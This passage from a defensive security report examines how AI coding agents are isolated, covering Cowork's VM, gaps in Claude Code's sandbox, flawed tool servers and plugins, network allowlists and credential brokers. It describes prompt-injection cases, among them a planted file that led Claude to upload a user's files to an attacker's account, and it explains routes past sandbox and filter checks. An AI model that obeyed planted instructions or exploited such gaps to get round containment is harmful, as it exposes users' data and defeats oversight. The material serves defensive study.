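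Claude Cowork also works on the user's own files, but its users are mostly office workers, who need a boundary that doesn't rely on them to judge whether commands are safe. Cowork therefore runs code in a full VM, using the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. The VM can access only two folders on the computer, the one the user has chosen and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the VM. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the VM's kernel and would keep working even if the agent took complete control of the VM.

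The VM slows startup and makes the activity inside it harder to monitor. Companies often run security software that monitors every process on an employee's computer, but the whole VM appears to this software as a single process, with no view of what runs inside. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic concludes that isolation should match the user's capacity for oversight. This works as a rule for deciding who may grant exceptions, but less well as a reason to give developers weaker isolation. The developer in the running example knows shell commands well enough to judge the one that starts the tests, but she can't judge what the tests will do unless she reads all of their code. A flaw in the kernel would also expose her laptop as easily as an office worker's.

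Developers may not be using even the weaker form of isolation. In a survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The sample was small, and he recruited respondents through his professional network, a start-up community and his university, so he treats the figure as an informal signal.

### Where the agent loop runs

Engineers can put the agent loop, the orchestration code's cycle of calling the model and running its tools, inside the sandbox or outside.

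Cowork originally ran the agent loop inside the VM. No process outside the VM could grant an exception, so neither a hostile prompt nor a tired user could lead to one. But any problem starting the VM stopped the whole product from working. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the user's computer and ran only the code in the VM. Claude can now respond when the VM fails and help the user find the cause.

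The VM still limits the files and network addresses that code run by the agent can reach, so Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal. But the loop handles untrusted text and configuration and now runs outside the VM, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in it would gain access to the user's own computer.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the VM. They had been hard to audit there and tended to break when the VM was updated, and some could not run there at all because they needed other programs on the computer, such as a database. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. Because these servers now run outside the VM, a flawed one can do more damage than it could in the original design.

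Hosted services often keep an agent's code and files together. *Tide* (2026) describes platforms where each agent has its own microVM containing the orchestration code, the project files and all the processes the agent starts. Only the model runs elsewhere. This arrangement suits a service whose machines hold nothing of the user's beyond what the task needs.

The coding agent's loop also runs inside its container, so a flaw in the loop doesn't expose the laptop, but a malicious test could attack the loop. The developer could run the tests in a second sandbox inside the container. With Claude Code's sandbox, this may require a compatibility setting that Anthropic warns considerably weakens the sandbox, so she would be relying mostly on the outer container.

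Wherever the loop runs, the components that enforce the limits should be beyond the agent's reach. Abdollahi and colleagues take this furthest by putting the agent in one VM and its supervisor in another, and using security features of the processor to separate the two from each other and from the host. The agent's VM has no usable network or storage of its own, so it has to send each request to the supervisor, which checks the policy, adds credentials and records the operation. Even an attacker who controlled the kernel of the agent's VM would be subject to the policy.

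In tests on a development board, the design cut network throughput by 51–70% compared with running both parts in one VM, although the researchers expect little effect on typical agent tasks. The design also needs modified processor firmware, so it is a research prototype that the developer couldn't install today. It doesn't prevent misuse of services that the policy permits, and it adds the supervisor's whole VM to the trusted computing base.

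### What stays outside the sandbox

NVIDIA found that many products sandbox only an agent's command-line tools, though people may assume the sandbox covers the whole agent. Hooks, which are commands that the orchestration code runs automatically at set moments, often run outside it. So do tools for editing and searching files, scripts that come with skills, and the commands that start local tool servers.

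Claude Code's built-in sandbox has the same gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, the sandbox is off by default, and once on it covers shell commands and the processes they start. Several things remain outside:

- Hooks, local tool servers and various helper programs run with the user's full access.
- The built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. If a sandbox setting hides a file from shell commands, the file-reading tool can still open it.
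- When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. If the user has a standing rule that allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt.
- On Windows, or when a required program is missing, commands run without any sandbox unless someone has told Claude Code to refuse to start.

The gap is less serious for the file tools than for hooks and tool servers. A file tool runs inside the Claude Code process and doesn't start other programs, so a check on its arguments can cover everything it does. Hooks and tool servers can start any program, and in some earlier versions, hooks from a cloned project could run before the user had agreed to trust the project.

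Administrators can turn off the retries and require the sandbox at start-up. The user has to put the whole agent behind one boundary to close the remaining gaps, which NVIDIA also recommends. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists several ways to do this, including a VM, a container, and a separate program that applies the Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions to all of Claude Code. It describes the shell-only sandbox as insufficient for unattended work. In the running example, everything except the tool server is already inside the container.

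A tool that runs outside the isolated environment has to check file paths itself, which is easy to get wrong when a folder contains symbolic links, entries that point to a file or folder somewhere else. For example, a file tool may be allowed to read only the project folder, but the cloned repository in that folder contains a link to a location outside it. The link's own path begins with the name of the project folder, so a check of the path's text passes. The operating system then follows the link and opens a file that the rule was meant to protect. Based on its experience building Cowork, Anthropic advises resolving every link first and then checking the final location.

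The result of a path check must also still be correct when the tool opens the file. If another process changes a link in the path after the check, the tool may open a file it never checked. Wang and Zheng avoid this problem by leaving path rules to Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, instead of inspecting paths in their own supervisor. Seatbelt also checks the resolved location. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a rule that lets the agent write temporary files has to name `/private/tmp`.

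A program inside the container that follows the same link can reach only the files available in the container, but a file tool running directly on the laptop would open the developer's own file.

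## Flaws in orchestration code, plugins and tool servers

Code that runs outside the sandbox usually has all of the user's privileges, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it does not need to escape a container. The Hacker News (2025) describes such a flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor's design relied on data from tool servers being harmless, so hostile data could lead the agent to run commands with the developer's privileges. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.

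Orchestration code is a tempting target for other reasons too. It reads configuration from projects that strangers wrote, and it routinely starts other programs. It is also new and large. After Claude Code's source leaked in March 2026, Phoenix Security reported that it had more than 512,000 lines. Much of that code, such as the part that draws the interface, has little to do with security, but the total is still far more than Anderson thought anyone could validate. Most of the known failures follow from something the programmers took for granted.

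### Local files and connections

Developers expect to open a folder without running anything in it. Claude Code asks whether they trust a folder before it starts work there, but between mid-2025 and January 2026 Anthropic received three reports of flaws that took effect before that question. In the simplest case, a repository's settings file defined a hook. Claude Code read the settings during startup and ran the hook before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. In the other two cases, it also processed input from the folder too early.

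The model was not involved, so training it better would not have helped. In the running example, the hook would have run inside the container, where it could damage the project but not take the code-hosting token. If the developer had opened the same repository directly on her laptop, the hook could have read all her files. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code read or run a project's configuration only after the user accepts the prompt. Anthropic advises other builders to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet.

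This fix makes the prompt itself more important. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a regression in Claude Code's trust dialog and an inconsistency in how settings from different places apply, which together let a cloned repository run code outside the sandbox after a single keypress. On automated build and test machines, it needed no keypress. The design relied on someone being there to read and understand the question. Automated machines have no such person, so the safer default there is to ignore a project's own settings unless an administrator has approved them.

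Files in a repository can also mislead the agent later in a session. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that symbolic links in a malicious repository could lead six coding assistants to paths outside the project folder, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*. The assistants had accepted a path that appeared to stay inside the folder. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high-severity and fixed it. The general remedy is to resolve links before checking the path, as Cowork does.

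Programmers have made a similar mistake with network connections by assuming that every request to a service on the loopback address comes from the user. Only software on the same computer can reach that address, but this includes the web browser, which runs code from any site the user visits. TechRadar's *Security experts flag another worrying issue with Anthropic AI systems* reports a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-49596) in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing tool servers. A malicious website could make MCP Inspector run commands on the developer's machine. In June 2025, Anthropic added a secret token for each session and a check on which site a request came from.

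Researchers at Oasis found the same mistake in Paperclip, a platform that manages agents and their credentials. In its local development mode, Paperclip treated every request on the loopback address as coming from an administrator. In SC Media's *Paperclip authorization bug exploited, leads to control plane takeover*, Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs recommends requiring a login even in local mode and checking the host name in each request. Oasis also found a worse flaw (CVE-2026-41679), in which faulty authorisation checks let an attacker take over any Paperclip server reachable over the network. Paperclip is built to run system commands, so nothing else stopped an attacker once those checks failed.

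### Pinned plugins

A plugin can combine skills, commands, scripts and tool servers in one package. Red Hat (2026) warns that each component has all of the user's permissions and can call the next, although the user agreed only to install the plugin. Without further checks, anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever code is in its repository at that moment.

Marketplaces responded by pinning plugins. A reviewer checks one version, and the marketplace records its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

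In September 2026, the security company AIR showed that pinning a plugin to a reviewed version could fail in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked what they received. Git, the version-control program that fetches the code, lets a snapshot be requested by name as well as by hash, and whoever controls a repository chooses its names. That person could exploit the ambiguity to make a request for the reviewed version return different code, while the agent reported that it had installed the right version. The flaw in Gemini CLI was slightly different but had the same effect.

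Constantin (2026), in an article also called *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single line. After fetching the code, the agent checks the hash of the snapshot it received and stops if it differs from the pinned hash.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so malicious code could replace a plugin that someone installed months earlier. The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, which AIR says is realistic because its earlier research found 925 skills with hijacked repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for plugins, so independent figures would be welcome, but the flaw doesn't depend on those figures, and two of the four vendors confirmed it by fixing it.

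Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) lists Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 as the fixed versions. Google has retired Gemini CLI, won't fix it, and directs users to a newer agent, Antigravity. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its site refuses names that imitate commit hashes. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. Letting Copilot install plugins only from GitHub is therefore a reasonable workaround, but not for a company that uses Bitbucket or its own git server.

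Even when a tool server is successfully pinned to one release, its dependencies may still change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports a case that James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found on an administrator's workstation. A pinned tool server had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 had changed version, including the cryptography library. The pin fixed the server's own code, but the program that launched it did not use the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. Instead, the program selected the packages again each time it rebuilt the server's environment, about every two days.

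Hijacked packages often stay online for only minutes or hours. If one were available for 12 hours, a server rebuilt every two days would have about a one in four chance of installing it. On Corelight's workstation, such a package could have done serious damage because the tool servers made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

To fix this, Corelight installed each of five servers once from its lock file, started it directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their packages never changed. But frozen packages also miss security fixes. In one server, 40 packages were already older than those the launcher would have chosen that day. Every night Lagermann reviews the servers he maintains, and if he finds a vulnerability, he updates them the next morning. Few individual developers will do that, so limiting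 what a server can reach matters more for them.

This treatment is more important for the tool server in the running example than for the project's own libraries. Malicious code in a project library runs inside the container, but in a dependency of the tool server it runs on the laptop, with the server's login to the issue tracker.

### Text that turns into commands

Orchestration code turns some of a model's text into actions. If a tool passes a value from the model to another program without checking it, that program may treat the value as an instruction. Anthropic's tool server for git had a flaw of this type, called argument injection, where text supplied as data could act as an option that changes what a command does (CVE-2025-68144). TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* lists two other flaws in the server. One let requests bypass the check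 on file paths (CVE-2025-68145), and the other let them create new repositories without restriction (CVE-2025-68143).

Cyata, which found these flaws, used injected text to combine the git server with a server that reads and writes files, which let it run its own code. Anthropic fixed all three flaws in version 2025.12.18, about six months after Cyata's report. A tool server's programmers should treat each value from the model like input from a stranger on a website, since a stranger may have written it. Cyata also warns that two servers that each look safe alone can be dangerous together. A company that approves servers one at a time could miss this problem.

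Some combinations of tools are dangerous even without a coding error. In *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, Paz describes an attack on Anthropic's desktop application in which a hostile calendar entry led Claude to run code through a different extension. The extensions are tool servers that run without a sandbox and with the user's full privileges. LayerX, which did the research, gave the problem the maximum severity score, but Anthropic decided not to fix it. No component had malfunctioned, except perhaps the model. LayerX objects that nothing outside the model stopped data from a public source from reaching a tool that runs commands. Until such a barrier exists, users can avoid having extensions that read public data installed alongside extensions that run commands.

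Configuration can also turn into commands. To start a local tool server, MCP's standard software kits run a command named in the configuration. Ox Security found that the kits run this command even when it doesn't start a working server. Anthropic described this behaviour as expected in its dispute with Ox, and argued in a statement to Ox, quoted by ITPro, that the user has to approve changes to the configuration file.

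This is a good answer when the person who approves the change owns the computer, but not when a web application lets its visitors fill in the configuration. GPT Researcher, an agent that writes research reports, let users supply the command for a custom tool server and ran it on the machine hosting the application. Its developers had treated the command as a setting, although it was a program to run.

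Ox found ten vulnerabilities of this family in popular projects. Xakep's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026) reports that patches were available by April 2026 for three of them, in LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224) and DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015). Flowise and Upsonic each accepted only a short list of commands, but Ox got past both lists by using the options of a permitted command.

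A more reliable fix is to let users choose from tool servers the operator has set up, and never accept a command from a user. Ox advises running the servers in a sandbox and treating any outside configuration as untrusted. Ox would prefer a change to MCP itself, which would protect every project that uses the standard kits. Anthropic instead added a warning to its security policy and left the responsibility with developers. The number of projects that made the same mistake suggests a warning won't be enough.

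### Tool servers without maintainers

Glow Labs found the flaw in the old Puppeteer browser server while studying how coding agents choose tool servers. The agents kept choosing servers whose owners had abandoned them. In one session, a developer asked for a GitHub server and the agent installed a retired one from Anthropic, although GitHub maintains its own.

Glow looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. Help Net Security reports that in 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the old server by name. The 98% therefore doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake. The retired packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, but a launcher may download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users is probably much lower.

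Security tools tend to miss these servers. A scanner for vulnerable dependencies reads the project's list of packages, but the agent starts the server through a launcher and never adds it to that list. The flaws also have no entries in the public vulnerability database, so a scanner that detected the server would have nothing to match it against. Software that monitors the laptop detects a trusted program installing a public package, which is routine on a developer's machine.

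Withdrawing the packages isn't practical either. The npm registry lets an owner remove an established package only if no other public package depends on it, it has only one owner and it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The retired GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week. Its maintainers said they would consider marking the npm package as deprecated, which produces a warning but doesn't stop installation.

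Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, thinks the makers of orchestration code could refuse to install deprecated servers, but says this works only if all of them do it. That seems too pessimistic, because any maker that added this check would protect its own users. Security teams can also add the check themselves, since many coding agents let administrators run a script before each tool call. Glow recommends that companies approve one server for each service, preferably from the service's owner, and search existing configuration files for deprecated servers.

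### Compromised distributors

On 29 October 2026, a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension containing malicious code that Anthropic had not written appeared in Cursor's extension marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours and affected up to 5,000 users, according to Business Standard's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). Like the agent-framework theft, the attack showed that a publisher's name does not guarantee what the software contains.

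Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes malicious code that ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. The code tried to give the attacker lasting access over SSH, a standard method of logging in to another computer. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or access tokens. The attacker could tell from the names which machines were worth returning to.

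Remote login failed on most machines, partly because turning on SSH requires administrator rights and partly because the malicious code contained errors. The extension still installed the attacker's key and a script that would start again after a reboot, so uninstalling the extension doesn't clean the machine. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) summarises Cursor's advice to disconnect an affected computer, run a repair script, rebuild the system if any doubt remains, and replace every credential stored on it. Cursor removed the extension, closed the marketplace while it checked its other extensions, changed its access keys and rebuilt the service.

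Accounts differ on where the tampered copy was. Cursor named its own marketplace, but the security company Phorion found the copy on Open VSX, a public registry that Cursor and similar editors rely on. A year earlier, the Eclipse Foundation, which operates the registry, had announced in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that it would automatically scan extensions at publication. If the tampered copy was scanned, the scan missed the tampering.

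The developer's container would not have protected her from this extension, because her editor runs on the laptop. She could run the editor's extensions inside the container too. Waiting a day before installing updates would also have protected her, because the malicious versions were gone by then. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends a short review period before updates are installed, and checks on a package's signature and origin where the marketplace supports them. It adds that companies need a faster route for urgent security fixes. Without one, the delay would leave the developer exposed to Plugin4Shell for longer.

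Attackers have compromised general development tools in the same way. Thoughtworks cites research by Wiz on a group called TeamPCP, which attacked LiteLLM, a gateway that gives programs access to language models, and Trivy, a security scanner. Users had reason to trust both tools. This attack was separate from the LiteLLM vulnerability that Ox found. The attackers used stolen credentials within hours, then explored the victims' cloud accounts. A clean release repairs the software, but the attackers keep their access until the victims replace the stolen credentials, and doing so the next morning may be too late.

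Marketplaces also accept new tools with little scrutiny. Ox submitted a harmless test server to 11 marketplaces for tool servers, and nine listed it. A listing is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked the publisher. The test doesn't show whether these marketplaces would have accepted real malware, because the server contained nothing malicious for a scanner to detect.

### Local and remote tools

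A developer who wants an issue-tracker tool can often choose between a server that runs on her laptop and one that the tracker's owner hosts. Anthropic considers this difference more important than it first appears, because users can inspect a local tool and pin its version but can do neither with a remote one. The Corelight case shows that even a local tool can change unless someone has locked its dependencies. A local server also has the disadvantage that it can read the laptop's files, unlike a remote one.

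| | Local tool server | Remote tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection before approval | The user can read the code and its lock file | The user has to trust the publisher or a reviewer |
| Changes after approval | Only through updates, which the user can block | At any time, without notice |
| Reach if it turns hostile | The user's files and programs, unless it runs in a sandbox | Data the agent sends it, and accounts the user has connected |
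| Main precautions | Lock the dependencies and run it in a sandbox | Limit its login, try it on fake data first, inspect what it returns |

For the issue tracker, a server hosted by the tracker's own company seems the better choice. The company already has the issues, so the developer shares little new data with it, and no extra program runs on her laptop. For a tool that reads local files or a private database, a locked and sandboxed local server is safer. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises users to treat all others as untrusted.

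A fake-data test catches a server that is already hostile or mishandling data, but a remote server can pass the test and change the next day. Checks on remote tools therefore have to continue while the agent is using them.

MCP has changed to give users more control over these connections. It launched in November 2024 without a built-in way to check who may use a server. The news aggregator Head Topics has summarised the later revisions. In 2025, MCP adopted OAuth, a standard that lets someone grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The July 2026 revision changed how a client, the program that connects an agent to a server, identifies itself. It deprecated the older method, in which a client registers with each login service as it connects. Instead, the client points to a published document that describes the client. The client must also check which login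 service issued a response, so that a hostile service can't pass off its own response as another's.

These rules make it harder to impersonate a client or a login service. They don't show whether an approved server's code has changed or check the text it returns. Servers from MCP's first year may predate all of these rules.

Head Topics also describes guidance from May 2026 in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends putting a gateway in front of every tool server. The gateway checks the caller's identity and permissions and keeps a log, so that a company doesn't have to trust each server to do this properly. Microsoft gives similar advice and adds that companies should pin tool definitions, the names and descriptions that the model reads. Pinning can catch a server that adds hostile instructions to a tool's description after approval, but not one that keeps the description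 and changes what the tool does.

A gateway also has difficulty stopping attacks that pass from one server to another. Unit 42 tested what happens when an attacker compromises one of five tool servers connected to an agent. According to Head Topics, instructions from the compromised server entered the model's input and influenced the agent's calls to servers that the attacker had never touched. A gateway that checks each call separately would allow these calls, because they come from the right agent and use tools it is permitted to use. To block them, the gateway would also need a record that the model had read text from the compromised server, which the labels in information-flow control provide.

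The gateway then becomes part of the trusted computing base and an attractive target. Attackers have already compromised LiteLLM once, a gateway that sits in front of models instead of tool servers.

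## Network access and credentials

The proxy in the running example checks each outgoing connection against a list of two destinations, so it must first determine where the connection is going. A program usually contacts a website in four steps. It looks up the site's name in DNS to get an IP address, connects to that address, sets up encryption with the server, and sends its request. Engineers can put a check at any of these steps.

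### Where an allowlist takes effect

| Check on | What it reveals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookups | The name a program looks up | Connections to an address the program already has |
| IP addresses | The address and port of every connection | Which of several sites at a shared address the program wants |
| Requests to a web proxy | The name of the site | The content of encrypted requests, and traffic from programs that don't use the proxy |
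| The start of an encrypted connection | The name the program gives for the site | The request itself, including any account or file it names |
| Decrypted requests | The full request | What the service does with it afterwards |

Vercel, a cloud company, sells a sandbox for running agents' code. A post by cramforce about its design explains why Vercel rejected the first three checks for enforcing an allowlist of sites. A program can skip the name lookup, and one address can host many unrelated sites. A web proxy doesn't handle databases, and each program has to be set up to use it. In the running example, this last problem is inconvenient but doesn't make the container less safe, because the container has no other route out and a program that ignores the proxy fails to connect.

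Vercel's firewall instead reads the server name indication (SNI), the site name that a program normally sends unencrypted when it starts an encrypted connection. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how the firewall runs on the host computer, outside the microVM, and receives all the sandbox's name lookups and outgoing TCP connections (the kind most programs use). It checks the site's name against one list and its address against another. If both pass, it forwards the traffic without decrypting it.

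The program supplies the site name itself, so the name may be false. Where many sites share a server, a program could give an approved name at the start and request a different site once encryption hides the request. A new standard, Encrypted Client Hello, also hides the true name. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that an observer could then tell that someone had contacted a site hosted by Cloudflare, but not which one. A firewall can still read an outer name, but that name may belong to the hosting company, so putting it on an allowlist could allow connections to every site that uses it.

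To inspect the request itself, the firewall has to decrypt it. It creates a certificate authority, which issues the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and the sandbox is set up to trust it. The firewall can then stand in for the website, read the request and open a second encrypted connection to the real site. Vercel does this only for domains where a rule requires it. Cloudflare (2026) creates a separate authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key outside the sandbox, so a program in one sandbox can't use the key to impersonate websites to another.

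These checks don't help with traffic that bypasses them. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to name lookups, which can carry data out, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). According to Docker's release notes (2026), lookups now follow the network policy. The product also blocked ICMP, the protocol behind ping, when it created a network but not when it rebuilt one after a restart, a flaw listed as CVE-2026-12539 in stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes Docker Sandboxes*. The programmers had assumed that a rule set once would persist. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted checks to cover start-up and recovery because of this kind of mistake. Applying the rule every time the network starts fixes it.

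### What an allowed destination lets the agent do

Even a perfectly enforced allowlist can let data out. Claude Cowork's list included the address of Anthropic's API, because Cowork has to call the model there. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that this was enough to steal a user's files.

The attack started with a malicious file in the folder that the user had opened to Claude. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to send them to Anthropic's Files API. The proxy let the request through because the Files API has the same address as the model, which was an approved destination. The files then arrived in the attacker's account.

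Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach at that address. The company had allowed access to its own API, which also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

To fix this, Anthropic put a second proxy inside the VM to intercept traffic to the API. The proxy admits only requests that carry the token issued to that VM for the session, so it rejects the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Anthropic's servers could not do this filtering because they cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

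Running the proxy inside the VM may make the fix weaker than it needs to be, because a program that took complete control of the VM could presumably tamper with the proxy. A proxy on the host could make the same check more safely if it had the session's token. Vercel and Docker both put their proxies on the host.

Docker's proxy, which adds the user's credentials to requests, had a related flaw (CVE-2026-105452). It removed a credential supplied from inside the sandbox only if it recognised the value, so a program there could supply an attacker's credential in another header. Some services would then treat the request as coming from the attacker's account, and the attacker could obtain any data in the request. It is safer to remove every credential that comes from the sandbox before adding the right one.

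The coding agent's two destinations, the model provider and the package registry, need similar rules. A hostile test could contain a key for the attacker's account at the model provider and use it to upload the developer's source code to that account. Many registries accept new packages from anyone with an account, so the test could also publish the code as a package. The developer could have the broker supply the key for the provider and discard any other, and have the proxy allow downloads from the registry but block uploads. Both rules require decrypting the traffic, because permitted and forbidden requests go to the same site.

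Wildcards make an allowlist entry much broader. Docker warns that the default list for its sandboxes includes every address ending in googleapis.com, which covers many Google services besides AI. A developer who needs only one of them should replace the wildcard with that service's address.

A rule about a request's content also depends on the checker and the service reading the request the same way. Docker's proxy was supposed to mask the login tokens that some services return. It matched those services' names case-sensitively, but DNS ignores case, so a name with different capitals could escape the rule (CVE-2026-105570). Hackaday describes a similar mismatch in Docker's main software, where an oversized request could reach an authorisation plugin as an empty one (CVE-2026-34040). A checker should convert names to one standard form before comparing them, and refuse any request it can't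 read in full.

### What an allowed service can reach

An allowed service may have network access that the agent lacks, as the flawed package registry did in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that an allowlist gives an agent the network access of any listed destination the agent can take over. People who write allowlists usually consider what data could leave through each entry, but they also need to consider what the service behind it can contact.

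A designer can work this out from a graph of services, in which an arrow from one component to another means that the first can send requests to the second. Let *N*(*x*) be everything that component *x* can contact directly, and let *F* be the components that an attacker could take over. The agent's reach, *R*, is the smallest set that satisfies two rules:

- *R* contains everything in *N*(container).
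- If *R* contains a component *x* that is also in *F*, then *R* contains everything in *N*(*x*).

A component outside *F* adds only itself, because it still follows its own rules about which requests to pass on.

Suppose the registry in the running example is a package proxy, a server on the developer's company network that downloads libraries from PyPI and keeps copies for staff. The container can contact the proxy, the model provider's API, the credential broker and the tool server. Nobody has restricted the proxy's own connections, so it can contact PyPI, the rest of the internet, and the company's build server and customer database.

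| What an attacker can take over | What the package proxy can contact | The agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Anything | 4: package proxy, model API, broker, tool server |
| Package proxy | Anything | 8: the same four, PyPI, the rest of the internet, build server, customer database |
| Package proxy | PyPI only | 5: the same four and PyPI |

Restricting the package proxy therefore removes the database, the build server and nearly all of the internet from the agent's reach, without changing the agent's allowlist. The number of items the agent can reach is a poor measure of risk, since "the rest of the internet" and the broker each count as one. Which items it can reach matters more.

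The restriction achieves less if an attacker can also take over the tool server, which runs on the laptop. If the laptop can contact the issue tracker, the build server and the whole internet, the agent's reach returns to eight, with the tracker in place of the customer database. The developer would have to restrict the tool server's connections as well. Nobody can list *F* with confidence, because some flaws are undiscovered, but she can repeat the calculation for each service in turn, assuming that only that one has failed.

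The Japanese version of GitLab's post, *サンドボックスの閉鎖性は、AIエージェントが到達できる範囲で決まる*, recommends limiting a package proxy to the registries it serves. It also recommends blocking administrative functions and the renewal of access tokens, which a program that only downloads files never needs. Connections through such a proxy are normally short, with small downloads and few failures, so a connection that stays open or a run of requests for packages that don't exist should raise an alert. GitLab would also treat any internal service that an untrusted program can contact as if it were exposed to the internet.

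A company can restrict its own package proxy but not a service that someone else runs. In October 2026, AIR, the security company that found Plugin4Shell, reported a flaw of this kind in Vercel Sandbox's network filter. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that a program in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made certificate, which could cause that server to contact the attacker's server and pass on data. The filter would not block this because the sandbox itself had contacted only an approved destination.

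The filter relied on data stopping at the approved server. The attacker did not need to take over that server, so *F* should also include any service that contacts other addresses at a caller's request. Anthropic had dealt with a similar risk in Cowork by blocking headers that make its servers fetch things.

The problem was still unpatched when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October. According to AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman, Vercel had said it needed time because it was unclear how to fix the problem. AIR had found no evidence of attacks, though it couldn't rule them out. Judging by Tuttle's description of the firewall, decrypting more of the traffic might help, because the sandbox's certificate would then go to the firewall instead of the approved server.

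Access can also change during a session, as Meta's rule allows. Tuttle suggests removing access to the package registry after a trusted setup stage, and Vercel lets a controlling program do this without restarting the sandbox. But some packages run code during installation, before access is removed, and a program could hide data among the project's files and send it when network access returns.

### How a credential broker works

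Anyone who copies a token can use it from another computer, possibly even after the sandbox has closed. A broker prevents this by keeping the token outside the sandbox. In Tuttle's account of Vercel's version, a program in the sandbox sends its request without the real credential. The firewall decrypts the request and checks the destination. It can also check the path, headers and method (which usually indicates whether the request reads or changes data). If the request matches a rule, the firewall adds the credential and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection.

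Docker's *Security model* describes the same arrangement, with a proxy on the host. In Cloudflare's version, the owner can replace a secret in one place and the next request uses the new one. The broker handles decrypted requests and real credentials, so it is an obvious target.

Without a broker, a secret can easily end up in the model's input. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an agent that opens a project's settings file to find the name of an API key, and so reads the key as well. The article cites figures from GitGuardian, a company that searches code for secrets. GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, and found that code written with AI leaked them at roughly twice the general rate. Docker sells a product that addresses this problem. The comparison also doesn't establish that the agents caused the difference, because programmers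 who use them may work on other kinds of projects or review their code less carefully.

A broker also protects only the credentials that go through it. On 24 July 2026, Docker released an experimental feature that let users connect to a sandbox over SSH and, by default, passed their API keys into the sandbox. Docker changed the default five days later.

### Approvals that did not tie a key to its destination

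Docker Sandboxes can load third-party kits, which configure an agent and request the access it needs. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains that could receive her API key. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, in later sessions the broker checked only whether she had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, and no longer compared the request's destination with the recorded domains. If an update to the kit named an attacker's server, the broker would send the real key there without prompting her.

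The microVM's isolation held, and no program inside it ever had the key. But once a key was approved for one service, the broker would send it to any destination the kit specified. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw, CVE-2026-136998. PCQuest lists 13 affected services and reports that versions from 0.43.0 onwards were vulnerable until Docker released 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The new version checks that the destination is approved, and it treats a credential with no approved destination as missing.

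The published findings do not confirm widespread theft. Logs would be of little help in detecting it, because they recorded that the broker allowed a connection but not that it added a key. Developers who ran a third-party kit on an affected version should replace their keys even if the log looks normal. The token in the running example could be exposed in the same way if the broker let a project's configuration set the address of the code-hosting site.

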